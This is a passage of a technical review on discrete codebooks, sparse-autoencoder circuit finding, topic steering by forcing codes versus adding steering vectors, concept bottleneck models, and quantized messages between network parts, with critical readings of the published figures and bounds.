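In eight of the nine settings, the codes were also more alike when the decoder received only the codes, probably because they then had to carry every detail needed for the reconstruction, which left less room for the distinctions that matter to the task. If the same holds inside a language model, putting codebooks only on the attention heads and leaving the MLP blocks continuous might give clearer codes than putting codebooks everywhere. It may not hold, however, because a codebook model is trained to predict text and might learn to drop details that a reconstruction has to preserve.

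### Counting codes to study planning

Discrete codes have an advantage even if nobody can interpret them, because it is easy to count how often they occur and which ones occur together. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used such counts to study whether a language model prepares for later tokens before it writes the next one. They trained one VQ-VAE to compress all the model's processing of a text so far into a single code $A$, and another to compress the model's final activation at a later token into a code $B$. They then measured the mutual information between the two:

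$$I(A; B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Suppose $A$ and $B$ each take the values 1 and 2 equally often. If they always match, their mutual information is 1 bit, because you can determine one from the other. If they match three quarters of the time, it is 0.19 bits, and if they are independent, it is zero.

In small models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. Other models had to find a path through a network of numbered points. On short paths, with two points between start and goal, the earlier processing instead contained more information about the second point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

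Each of these puzzles had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model trained in the usual way gave one correct answer on a short path, its earlier processing shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, which it solved only 60 per cent of the time, the ratio was 1.45. The model seems to represent correct answers it doesn't give, though less clearly on hard problems.

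Cho and colleagues also use on-off features to measure information. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of several positions and layers in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, and estimated the entropy of the activations there. The entropy rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off, which happened later in deeper layers. They conclude that each layer can hold only a limited amount of information about the text so far.

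These measurements are averages over many texts, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explicitly don't treat their codes as meaningful. They also compare values only within an experiment, because the values depend on how the VQ-VAE assigns codes. A codebook model would need no separate VQ-VAE, because its own codes are already discrete and include everything that a quantized component passes on. But with eight active codes per head, there are far too many combinations to count, so a researcher would have to count single codes or pairs and could miss information that depends on larger combinations.

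### Finding circuits with the strongest feature

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, look for circuits among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In one task, two people finish a meeting, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. In the matching negative examples, a third person does the giving, so there is no clear answer.

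They train a sparse autoencoder on the heads' outputs for only ten examples, five of each kind. For each head and example, they keep the number of the strongest feature, called the argmax, and ignore its strength. This number serves as a code. If $P$ is the set of codes that a head uses on positive examples and $N$ is the set it uses on negative ones, the head's score is

$$\frac{|P \setminus N|}{|P \cup N|},$$

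the share of its codes that occur only in positive examples. A head with codes 3, 17 and 42 on positive examples and 17 and 88 on negative ones scores 2/4 = 0.5. Heads with high scores probably belong to the circuit, because they do something different when the task has an answer.

O'Neill and Bui compared their results with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. Their method identified the right heads more accurately than three established methods, usually in less than 15 seconds. A variant that counts pairs of codes in different heads also did better than the established methods on all but one task. For the task with names, they also kept only 40 heads active and replaced the outputs of the others with their outputs on corrupted examples. The correct name still scored 3.62 higher than the wrong one, compared with 3.55 in the full model and −2.23 when the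 active heads were 40 chosen at random from outside the circuit. They chose the cut-off for including a head by checking it against the known circuit. This would be impossible for a new task, although the best cut-off was similar for two of the tasks.

The codes work well here as labels for different kinds of behaviour, but O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret them. The method uses the codes only to pick out the heads. GPT-2 itself never runs on them, and the test of the circuit uses the heads' ordinary continuous outputs.

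Tamkin and colleagues expect codebooks to make circuits easier to find, but they leave this to future work. O'Neill and Bui's method would be a natural starting point, since every quantized head already has codes to compare, but it might need many more than ten examples. Their autoencoder has 200 features and learns from the task's own sentences, while a codebook has thousands of codes learned from general text. Some of those codes could differ between positive and negative examples only because the names in the examples differ.

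## Steering generated text by switching codes on

Steering a model means changing its output by changing its activations while it runs. If a code represents football, switching it on should make the model write about football. Tamkin and colleagues tested this on both of their language models, using the versions with codebooks on the attention heads and $k = 8$. Steering these models is harder than swapping states in the finite-state-machine model, because every head has eight active codes and a story has no list of correct continuations.

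### Forcing a topic code

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find codes that are active on more than half the tokens of some passage. A code that stays on for so long is more likely to follow the topic than a particular word.
2. Read other passages where these codes are active, and keep the codes that are often on when the text is about the same topic.
3. Give the model an opening, such as "The war was fought", and force the chosen codes on at every token.
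4. Let the model continue, and force the codes on at every new token too.

A head outputs the sum of exactly $k$ codes, so the topic code has to take the place of something else. Let $S$ be the set of codes that the head would normally choose for the activation $a$, and $c_t$ the topic code. The milder intervention removes only the least similar of the chosen codes:

$$q_{\text{one}} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i - c_j + c_t, \qquad j = \arg\min_{i \in S}\, \text{sim}(a, c_i).$$

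The stronger intervention replaces all of them with copies of the topic code:

$$q_{\text{all}} = k\, c_t.$$

In the earlier example with $k = 2$, the activation (3, 4) switches on (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the output is (1, 3). Suppose (−1, 1) is the topic code. The milder intervention replaces (0, 2), the code less similar to the activation, with the topic code, so the output becomes (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2). The stronger intervention outputs (−2, 2) for every activation.

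When a head has several codes for one topic, the milder intervention switches on all of them, each in place of one of the least similar codes. The stronger intervention switches on $k$ copies of one code chosen at random from them. For football in the Wikipedia model, the milder intervention forces 18 codes and the stronger one forces 64 copies, out of 3,072 active codes per token.

### How often the topic appeared

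The table gives the percentage of generated texts that mention the topic. Tamkin and colleagues report the stronger intervention only for the Wikipedia model.

| Topic | Model | No steering | Least similar codes replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Wikipedia | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Video games | Wikipedia | 2.5 | 55 | 75 |
| Films | Wikipedia | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90 |
| Songs | Wikipedia | 20 | 32.5 | 85 |
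| Dragons | Stories | 2.5 | 65 | – |
| Slides | Stories | 2.5 | 95 | – |
| Flowers | Stories | 0 | 90 | – |
| Fire | Stories | 2.5 | 100 | – |
| Babies | Stories | 0 | 90 | – |
| Friends | Stories | 42.5 | 75 | – |
| Princesses | Stories | 40 | 87.5 | – |

Switching codes on affects what the model writes. The stronger intervention for video games changed only 4 of the 384 heads, and three quarters of the resulting texts mentioned video games. The topic often appears many words after the opening, at a point where it fits. For example, when steered towards songs, the model continued "The team won" with text about a Grammy award for a gospel album. This suggests that the codes do more than make one word more likely at the next position.

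All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there were probably 40 texts per condition. If so, the milder intervention raised the number of texts mentioning films from 11 to 17 and the number mentioning songs from 8 to 13, and increases that small could easily be chance. The stronger intervention raised the numbers to 36 and 34, which is unlikely to be chance.

The measure of success is crude, because a text counted if it contained any word from a short list. For video games the list was just "game", which would also fit a report on a football match. The football list includes "goal", "player" and "league", which suit most team sports, and the printed football example is about American football. The list for princesses includes "king". If the search also matched parts of words, "looking" and "making" would have counted, which might help to explain why 40 per cent of unsteered stories passed.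 The same lists apply with and without steering, so they can't account for the large increases, but they are a poor measure of how specific the codes are. Counting how often "game" appears in texts steered towards football would be an easy check.

A bigger gap is that Tamkin and colleagues did not measure fluency. They write that the model introduces topics "in a largely natural way", but in the caption to their steered children's stories they call the generations "often incoherent". In one story that counts as a success, a big cake wants to escape and explore the world, and thinks about how to use the slide. The model is tiny and may write odd stories without steering too, so finding out how much harm steering does would require counting the coherent stories with and without it.

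### Adding a steering vector

The usual way to steer an ordinary transformer is to add a vector to its activations:

$$h \to h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is typically the residual stream at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. The vector is usually added at every token the model generates.

Researchers mostly find $v$ by contrast. They collect pairs of texts, one of which shows the desired behaviour while the other doesn't, such as the same question followed by a refusal and by a helpful answer. They run the model on both and record the activations $h_+$ and $h_-$. The simplest steering vector is the average difference over $N$ pairs:

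$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h_{+,i} - h_{-,i}\big).$$

If one pair has the activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), and another has (2, 4) and (1, 2), the differences are (2, 0) and (1, 2), and their average is $v$ = (1.5, 1). Subtracting within pairs removes much of what the two texts share, such as the subject of the question.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this average is the choice of $v$ that minimises the average squared distance between $h_- + v$ and $h_+$. The derivative with respect to $v$ is zero exactly when $v$ equals the average difference. The proof does not cover the text that the model then writes. In tests on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, the average difference also gave the highest accuracy on multiple-choice questions about all seven behaviours tested. For corrigibility, which is willingness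 to accept correction, its accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a vector taken from a trained classifier.

Another method, which uses the direction in which the differences vary most, reached 68 per cent. That direction may be unrelated to the behaviour. If every pair differed by the same vector, the differences wouldn't vary, and the method would find nothing even though a perfect steering vector existed.

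Each method also needed a strength, which Im and Li chose from six values between 0.5 and 3 by trying them on separate questions.

### The number of copies is a strength

Tamkin and colleagues argue that codes make this search unnecessary, because a user can substitute a code without trying many magnitudes. Their own two interventions weaken the argument. Both are cases of replacing the $n$ least similar codes with $n$ copies of the topic code:

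$$q_n = \sum_{i \in S_{k-n}} c_i + n\, c_t,$$

where $S_{k-n}$ contains the $k - n$ most similar codes. If a head has one topic code, the milder intervention is $n = 1$ and the stronger is $n = k$. After the head's output projection $W_h$, the topic code adds $n W_h c_t$ to the residual stream. This is a steering vector $v = W_h c_t$ with strength $\alpha = n$, combined with the removal of some other codes.

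The choice of $n$ strongly affects the result. The share of texts about songs was 32.5 per cent with the milder intervention and 85 per cent with the stronger one. Nobody could have known beforehand which would be needed, and an intermediate value of three or four copies may give the best compromise between topic and coherence. The user must also choose how many heads to change.

Codes make the search smaller, because there are only eight strengths to try per head. One copy of a code is exactly what the head adds when it selects that code without intervention. Eight copies give the best results, but they also take the network furthest from its normal operation. A head always selects eight different codes, so the network never received eight copies of one code during training. Eight copies also make the output unusually long. Eight codes of equal length at right angles to one another have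 a sum about 2.8 times as long as one code, while eight copies of one code have a sum eight times as long. The codes that a head selects together are probably more alike than that, which would narrow the gap.

### How reliable steering vectors are

Steering vectors work on average but fail in many individual cases. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For about a third of the questions, steering made the desired answer less likely. The share ranged from 3 per cent in the best set to 50 per cent in the worst. Rewording the prompts used to produce the vectors made little difference to the results, although it often changed the vectors' directions considerably.

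The best predictor of how well steering worked was whether the differences $h_+ - h_-$ for one behaviour all pointed in roughly the same direction. If they do, their average represents the behaviour well, but no single direction can represent it if the differences are scattered. Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along $v$.

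Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a way to predict steering failures in advance. Billa multiplied the residual stream at intermediate layers by the model's final matrix and counted how often the correct next token already had the highest score. Across 24 concepts and five models, a concept's highest rate at any layer correlated strongly with how well it could be steered (0.86 to 0.91). In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering raised the probability of a target continent by 0.77, but typically changed probabilities by less than 0.01 for concepts such as whether a number is odd or even. Small models were harder to steer. In the Pythia family, from which the largest codebook model comes, 5 of 23 concepts were steerable at 160 million parameters and 9 at 6.9 billion.

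A similar check on the tokens that a code makes more likely could help to choose which codes to force on.

In *AxBench*, the broadest comparison of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two Gemma models towards 500 concepts while the models followed ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score 0, even if the answer includes the concept.

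| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Finetuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer a concept | 0.543 |
| Average difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The steering methods did this badly even though Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for every concept and picked the best one using half of the instructions. Increasing the strength always made the models worse at following the instruction.

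*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) shows that the result for sparse autoencoders depends heavily on the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then looked for the threshold at which this share best predicted a tag. This is a more careful version of the rule for finding topic codes, because it tunes the threshold instead of fixing it at 50 per cent and uses labelled posts instead of a reader's judgement. The features they chose steered Gemma about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but less well than prompting.

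Jørgensen and Hansen present tuning the strength for each feature as an improvement on AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe tuning it for each concept, so better features are the likelier explanation for their result. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result therefore applies to topics for which the autoencoder has a clear feature, whereas AxBench uses concepts drawn at random from a long list of automatic labels. The codebook experiments have the same limitation, because they used topics for which someone had already found clear codes.

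### What each method makes easier

Codes are easier to browse for things to control than steering vectors, because once the codebook model exists, people can inspect its codes without writing pairs of contrasting texts for each topic. But the half-of-all-tokens rule only finds properties that persist through a passage. It would miss the code for months after a preposition, and it would also pick up codes that are active nearly everywhere, which a reader then has to discard. Switching codes on also only works for properties that have a code. If the model has no code for sarcasm, someone can still try to make a steering vector for it, as they can for any behaviour they can illustrate with examples.

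Choosing features because they look relevant is risky with either approach. Conmy and Nanda used a sparse autoencoder to break down steering vectors for GPT-2 XL into features. For anger, a single feature steered better than the whole vector. For weddings, the features that a person would pick as relevant did clearly worse than the whole vector, and some of the missing effect came from features active on the text that was subtracted to make the vector. Some codes that matter for a topic may likewise look irrelevant to a reader.

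Adding a vector keeps the existing activation but can push it to values that later layers didn't receive in training. Forcing a code discards information. If copies of the forced code replace all eight of a head's codes, the head no longer passes on any information about the text so far, and replacing only the least similar code may still remove something important. Later heads in a codebook model can still only output codes from their lists, which might limit how far a disturbance spreads, but the MLP blocks are continuous and don't limit it this way.

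Vectors allow finer control than codes because their strength can take any value, including negative ones. Im and Li steered models away from behaviours by subtracting the same vectors. A codebook has no negative codes, so the natural counterpart would be to block a code so that the head uses the next most similar one, but the topic experiments only switch codes on.

The strongest argument for steering with vectors rather than codes is that vectors work on existing models. Codes require further training, and the resulting model predicts text less well even without steering.

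### A larger model with built-in concepts

The argument for accepting that drawback is that control should be more reliable in a model built for it. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, makes this argument in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, objecting that researchers use sparse autoencoders and similar tools to look for controllable concepts in models that may not have any. The company's own model has 8.4 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest codebook model. According to the release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

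Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model, and has no codebooks. As Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, it rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts before predicting the next token:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The first part comes from concepts that people defined and labelled in advance, the second from concepts the model discovered during training, and the third is a remainder. Because the final prediction step is linear, one can calculate each concept's exact contribution to an output. Unlike codes, the concepts have strengths between 0 and 1, and the predefined ones have names.

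Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) gives an example in which suppressing certain concepts stops the model from giving instructions for making explosives. An outside test, reported in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), was much less encouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues asked the model to spot medical emergencies and other hazards in short descriptions of patients. On cases written by a physician, it caught 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, the researchers selected the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard and set them to various strengths.

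| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Setting the hazard concepts to zero worked best of the five strengths, which is strange because suppressing them should hide hazards if it has any effect. It also did no better than suppressing random concepts. After the random suppression, the model caught 31 per cent of the hazards it had missed before and 38 per cent of those it had caught. That is almost what one would expect if its new answers were unrelated to its earlier ones. Some of the change may be sampling noise, because the baseline answers were randomly sampled.

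Basu and colleagues report that 99.92% of the concept strengths were below 0.01, and conclude that the concepts contribute very little to the model's internal state. Information can flow through the other parts of the sum. A codebook model with continuous MLP blocks has a similar bypass, although the topic results show that its codes do influence the text.

However, the test was hard. Before any steering, Steerling-8B flagged 35 per cent of hazards and 30 per cent of harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. Steering can't bring out knowledge that a model lacks, and making a model mention a topic is much easier than making it correct a medical judgement. The result is good evidence that named concepts don't guarantee control, but weak evidence about how well they would steer text towards a topic.

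The same study steered an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with a vector computed from the difference between hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed. At a strength of 1, the vector corrected 5 errors and caused 5, about the same as a random direction. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. This result is better than Steerling-8B's, but Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same cases they tested it on. The counts also cover only real hazards, so a vector that made the model flag hazards more readily in every case would also score well.

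### What a fair comparison would look like

None of these studies directly compares codes with steering vectors. Tamkin and colleagues discuss steering vectors as related work but test none, and AxBench includes no codebook model. The topic percentages can't be compared with the benchmark scores because they don't measure fluency, which counts for a third of the benchmark score.

A fair test could use the two versions of Pythia 410M that already exist, both trained further on Wikipedia, one with codebooks and one without:

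1. Choose topics from an independent list, before anyone looks for codes, and count the topics for which no code turns up as failures.
2. Use the same labelled passages to find the topic codes and to compute the average-difference vectors.
3. Steer the codebook model with codes and with vectors, and the ordinary model with vectors. Comparing the two methods on the same model separates the effect of the codes from the effect of the extra training.
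4. Try equally many settings for each method, such as one to eight copies and eight values of $\alpha$, and test the best ones on new openings.
5. Include random codes, random vectors and an opening sentence that simply mentions the topic.

One could score the results as Conmy and Nanda did, by plotting the share of texts containing target words against the model's loss on ordinary text while steering is switched on, for a range of strengths. The better method produces more texts on the topic at the same loss. For codebooks, the plot should show the total loss as well as the increase, since the codebook model starts at 2.74 and the ordinary one at 2.41. If steering with a vector raised the ordinary model's loss by 0.2, it would still predict text better than the unsteered codebook model. People or a language model should also rate the texts' fluency, because a check for target words would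 count a jumble of words containing "dragon" the same as a story about a dragon.

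## Discrete messages between the parts of a network

Tamkin and colleagues accept worse predictions in return for codes that people can read and switch on. Liu and colleagues instead hope codes will improve predictions, at least in situations that differ from training. Their method, discrete-valued neural communication, quantizes only the messages that each part of a network receives from the others.

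### From message to codes

A message is a vector of $m$ numbers. As in product quantization, the method cuts it into $G$ segments of $m/G$ numbers, replaces each segment with the nearest of $C$ codes, and joins the results end to end.

All segments of all messages share one codebook, whereas in the grouped codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues each chunk has its own. The receiver applies different weights to each segment, so the same code can mean different things at the start and end of a message. The shared codebook may therefore be closer to a common alphabet than to a common language, which is how Liu and colleagues think of it.

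Training follows the VQ-VAE, with a straight-through gradient, a codebook loss and a commitment loss with $\beta = 0.25$. Unlike in codebook features, the task loss doesn't update the codes, so they are trained only to move closer to the messages.

Liu and colleagues put the quantizer, written $q$ below, into three kinds of network.

- **Transformer.** The messages are the results of attention. In the last two layers, the stream $x$ at each position becomes $x + q(\text{attention output})$. The quantizer acts on the combined output of all heads, after the output projection, while Tamkin and colleagues quantize each head separately before it.
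- **Graph network.** Each object in a scene is a node with its own state $z_i$, and the network computes an edge vector $e_{ij}$ for each pair of objects. It then changes the state of node $i$ by $f\big(z_i, a_i, q(\sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij})\big)$, where $a_i$ is any action on the object. The quantizer acts on the sum of the edges, so a node receives one discrete message from all the others together.
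- **Modular recurrent network.** This network, called RIMs (recurrent independent mechanisms), consists of modules that update their states at each time step if the input is relevant to them. The modules then read from one another through attention, and the quantizer acts on what each module reads before the network adds it to the module's state.

In each case, the parts keep their own states as continuous numbers. For example, a position in the transformer can still use everything in its own residual stream.

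### A bound on sampling error

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about how far results on a sample of messages can differ from results on all messages. Let $\phi(h)$ stand for everything that happens after the quantizer, including the calculation of the loss. For one combination of codes $Q$, let $\phi_Q$ equal $\phi$ when the quantizer outputs $Q$ and zero otherwise, and let $\alpha$ be the largest size it can have. With $n$ independent samples and a fixed codebook, the following holds for all combinations at once with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

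$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_Q(q(h))] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_Q(q(h_i))\right| \le \alpha\sqrt{\frac{G \ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Each combination contributes about as much to the average loss in the sample as it does in general. The possible gap between the two shrinks with more samples and grows with the number of segments and, much more slowly, with codebook size.

The proof uses the fact that whenever the quantizer outputs $Q$, the rest of the network receives exactly the same vector, so $\phi$ has the same value. The only possible error in the sample is therefore in how often $Q$ occurs. If $Q$ makes up 3 per cent of all messages but 4 per cent of the sample, the error is 0.01 times $\phi(Q)$. A standard inequality limits this error for one combination, and extending it to all $C^G$ combinations adds $\ln C^G = G \ln C$.

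For continuous messages, Liu and colleagues cover the message space with small balls and treat each ball like a combination of codes. This replaces $G \ln C$ with $m \ln(4\sqrt{nm})$ and adds a term for how much the loss can vary within a ball, which they interpret as sensitivity to noise.

Their example of a discrete message is the sentence "John owns a car", with $G = 15$ and $C = 30$. These values match the sentence's 15 characters, counting spaces, and an alphabet of about 30. This gives $G \ln C = 15 \times 3.40 \approx 51$. For a continuous message with 100,000 dimensions and 100,000 samples, the corresponding number is $100{,}000 \times \ln 400{,}000 \approx 1.3$ million. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about $0.017\,\alpha$ for the discrete message and more than $2.5\,\alpha$ for the continuous one.

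Both numbers are upper limits on sampling error. The error can't exceed $2\alpha$ in any case, so the continuous bound gives no information, and the large gap between the two bounds doesn't show that networks with continuous messages generalize badly.

The theorem also doesn't account for how well the model fits. A codebook with a single code has $G \ln C = 0$ and therefore the best bound, but its messages carry no information. The theorem also assumes that new messages come from the same distribution as the sample, while the main hope is that the method helps when the distribution changes.

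The theorem is also limited because it treats each combination separately. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues prove a bound for the whole loss with a learned codebook, in which $C^G$ replaces $G \ln C$. For 15 segments and 30 codes, $C^G$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$, so the bound would need around $4 \times 10^{22}$ samples to be informative. The corresponding bound for continuous messages is even weaker, but neither is of practical use at this size.

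If noise moves a message slightly but its nearest codes stay the same, quantization removes the noise and the receiver gets the same message. However, noise can switch a message near the boundary between two codes from one to the other, and quantization then makes the effect of the noise larger.

### Results on pictures, physics and games

Liu and colleagues tested the transformer on Sort-of-CLEVR, which pairs pictures of coloured shapes with questions about one object (unary), two (binary) or three (ternary). The table gives the percentage of correct answers and how much it varied.

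| Attention output in the last two layers | Ternary | Binary | Unary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 57.3 ± 1.3 | 76.0 ± 1.4 | 97.8 ± 0.8 |
| Quantized, $G = 1$ | 58.5 ± 4.7 | 80.5 ± 7.5 | 98.5 ± 0.5 |
| Quantized, $G = 8$ | 62.7 ± 1.7 | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 98.8 ± 0.4 |
| Quantized, $G = 16$ | 61.3 ± 2.6 | 84.0 ± 2.9 | 98.0 ± 0.9 |

The gains are largest for questions about several objects, where information has to move between positions, as expected if better messages were the cause. The bound does not account for everything that affects the gains. For a given codebook size, $G = 1$ has the tightest bound, but its gains on binary and ternary questions were the smallest and by far the least stable.

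The other networks faced tests that differed from training in a specific way:

| Task | Network | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how shapes move on a grid | Graph | 5 objects | 3 or 2 objects |
| Predicting the motion of three balls | Graph | radius 3 | radius 2 |
| Adding numbers after a gap | Modular recurrent | gap of 500 tokens | gap of 1,000 tokens |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | Modular recurrent | 14 × 14 pixels | other resolutions |

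Quantized messages did better than continuous ones in all four tasks, though only moderately so for the digits. The shapes task suggests a possible reason. With five objects, each node receives the sum of four edge vectors, but with two objects it receives only one edge vector, which may be unlike any sum it received in training. The quantizer replaces that vector with codes the node has learned to process. This explanation is a guess, and quantization would only help in this way if the chosen codes were also roughly the right ones.

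In another test, graph networks predicted the next state in eight Atari games, starting from a later point in the game than in training. A score of 1 means the prediction always matched the true next state better than the alternatives.

| Game | Continuous | Quantized | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.199 | 0.288 | 0.0002 |
| BankHeist | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.00002 |
| Berzerk | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.066 |
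| Boxing | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.69 |
| DoubleDunk | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.044 |
| MsPacman | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.052 |
| Pong | 0.144 | 0.297 | 0.0004 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

Only five of the eight p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the text reports six statistically significant gains and calls the other two marginally significant. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization*, the conference version by Liu, Lamb and colleagues, repeats the count. The p-value for Boxing is 0.69, which isn't marginal by any standard. Dividing the threshold by eight to correct for the number of tests leaves three significant games. Still, quantized messages scored higher in all eight games, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if each result were a coin toss, so the evidence for some benefit is stronger than the evidence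 for a benefit in any particular game.

Liu and colleagues also quantized other parts of the networks. In the modular network, quantizing the inputs or the updates to the modules' states improved performance on the adding task, but much less than quantizing the messages did. In the graph network, quantizing each edge vector before the sum gave significantly worse results than quantizing the sum, and the results varied widely between runs.

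The modular network finding supports the idea that messages are the right place for a bottleneck. The graph network finding is harder to reconcile with that idea, because an edge vector is the closest thing in that network to a message from one object to another. If discrete symbols helped only by giving objects a common language, quantizing the edges should have worked too. Perhaps quantizing the sum helps because the sum is what reaches the receiver. A sum of four codes is usually not a code, so a receiver of quantized edges still gets unfamiliar vectors. Neither comparison tests whether the codebook has to be shared, which would require giving each segment or each part its own.

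The choice of tasks also favours the method. Liu and colleagues selected tasks in which communication between parts matters and the content of the messages can be described in discrete terms, such as whether another object blocks the way. They acknowledge that quantized messages can help only if communication matters, and that the bottleneck limits what the network can express.

### Letting the network choose the size of the bottleneck

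A scene with two objects probably needs a shorter description than a scene with five, so a fixed $G$ and $C$ will be too large for some inputs or too small for others. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) uses a small network that takes each message as input and selects one of $N$ quantizers for it. Each quantizer has its own codebook, number of segments $G_t$ and number of codes $C_t$. Training adds a penalty proportional to $G_t \ln C_t$ to discourage the network from always selecting the largest quantizer.

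In one experiment, the pool had options with 1, 2 or 4 segments and codebooks of 16, 64 or 256 codes, so the penalty term ranges from $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ to $4 \ln 256 \approx 22.2$. Including an option that leaves the message continuous also helped in some tasks. In the penalty, this option counts as a codebook with a billion codes, which adds $\ln 10^9 \approx 20.7$ per segment, less than four times the penalty for 256 codes. A network with this option can avoid the bottleneck for a fairly small penalty, so some of the gains may come from messages that aren't discrete.

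The bound for the adaptive method has two parts. If $p_t$ is the share of samples that use quantizer $t$, it is

$$\alpha\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t \sqrt{\frac{G_t \ln C_t + \ln(N/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2N \ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\,\right].$$

The sum is smaller when the network uses small quantizers where it can. The last term is a penalty for having a choice of quantizers, and it grows with the size of the pool. Liu and colleagues conclude that adapting can give a better balance between fit and generalization as long as the pool isn't too large.

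For the sizes above, though, the last term outweighs any saving from adapting. With all nine combinations in the pool, 100,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, that term alone is $0.0136\,\alpha$. A single fixed quantizer with 4 segments and 256 codes, the largest in the pool, has a total bound of $0.0112\,\alpha$. Even if the adaptive network used the smallest quantizer for every message, its bound would be $0.0199\,\alpha$. Adapting gives a better bound only if some messages need a far larger quantizer than any of these, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

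*Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization for Heterogeneous Representational Coarseness*, the conference version by Liu, Lamb and colleagues, reports the fullest results. The experiments used graph networks on seven Atari games and the grid of shapes, and included the original fixed-size method. The shifted test used newly collected images with ten kinds of cropping absent from training. "Adaptive" is the version that did best on average. In this version, the message passes through the quantizers in turn, from the one with the most segments to the one with the fewest, and the network picks one of the outputs.

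| Task | Ordinary test: continuous | Ordinary test: fixed | Shifted test: continuous | Shifted test: fixed | Shifted test: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.117 |
| BankHeist | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.198 | 0.251 | 0.271 |
| Berzerk | 0.436 | 0.584 | 0.335 | 0.483 | 0.512 |
| Boxing | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.678 | 0.701 | 0.761 |
| MsPacman | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.051 |
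| Pong | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.145 |
| Shapes | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.410 | 0.559 | 0.601 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.138 | 0.199 | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.182 |

On ordinary test images, fixed-size codes did worse than continuous messages in three of the eight tasks. On shifted images they did better in all eight, though in five of these the gain was smaller than the spread in the continuous network's scores. The clearest case is the grid of shapes, where both networks started at about 0.67 and the shift lowered the continuous network's score by 0.26 and the quantized network's by 0.11. This is the pattern to hope for from a method meant to help in unfamiliar situations, although much the same team ran both studies.

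The adaptive version did better than the fixed one in seven of the eight shifted tests. In MsPacman, it scored less than half as much as the fixed version on both ordinary and shifted images.

Liu and colleagues also found that the network selected smaller quantizers for tasks on which it did badly. This is surprising, since the method is based on the assumption that complex inputs need more capacity. They suggest that hard tasks may benefit from a tighter bottleneck, or that training on them may produce one that is too tight. The second explanation would fit MsPacman, where the adaptive network had the lowest score of all eight tasks.

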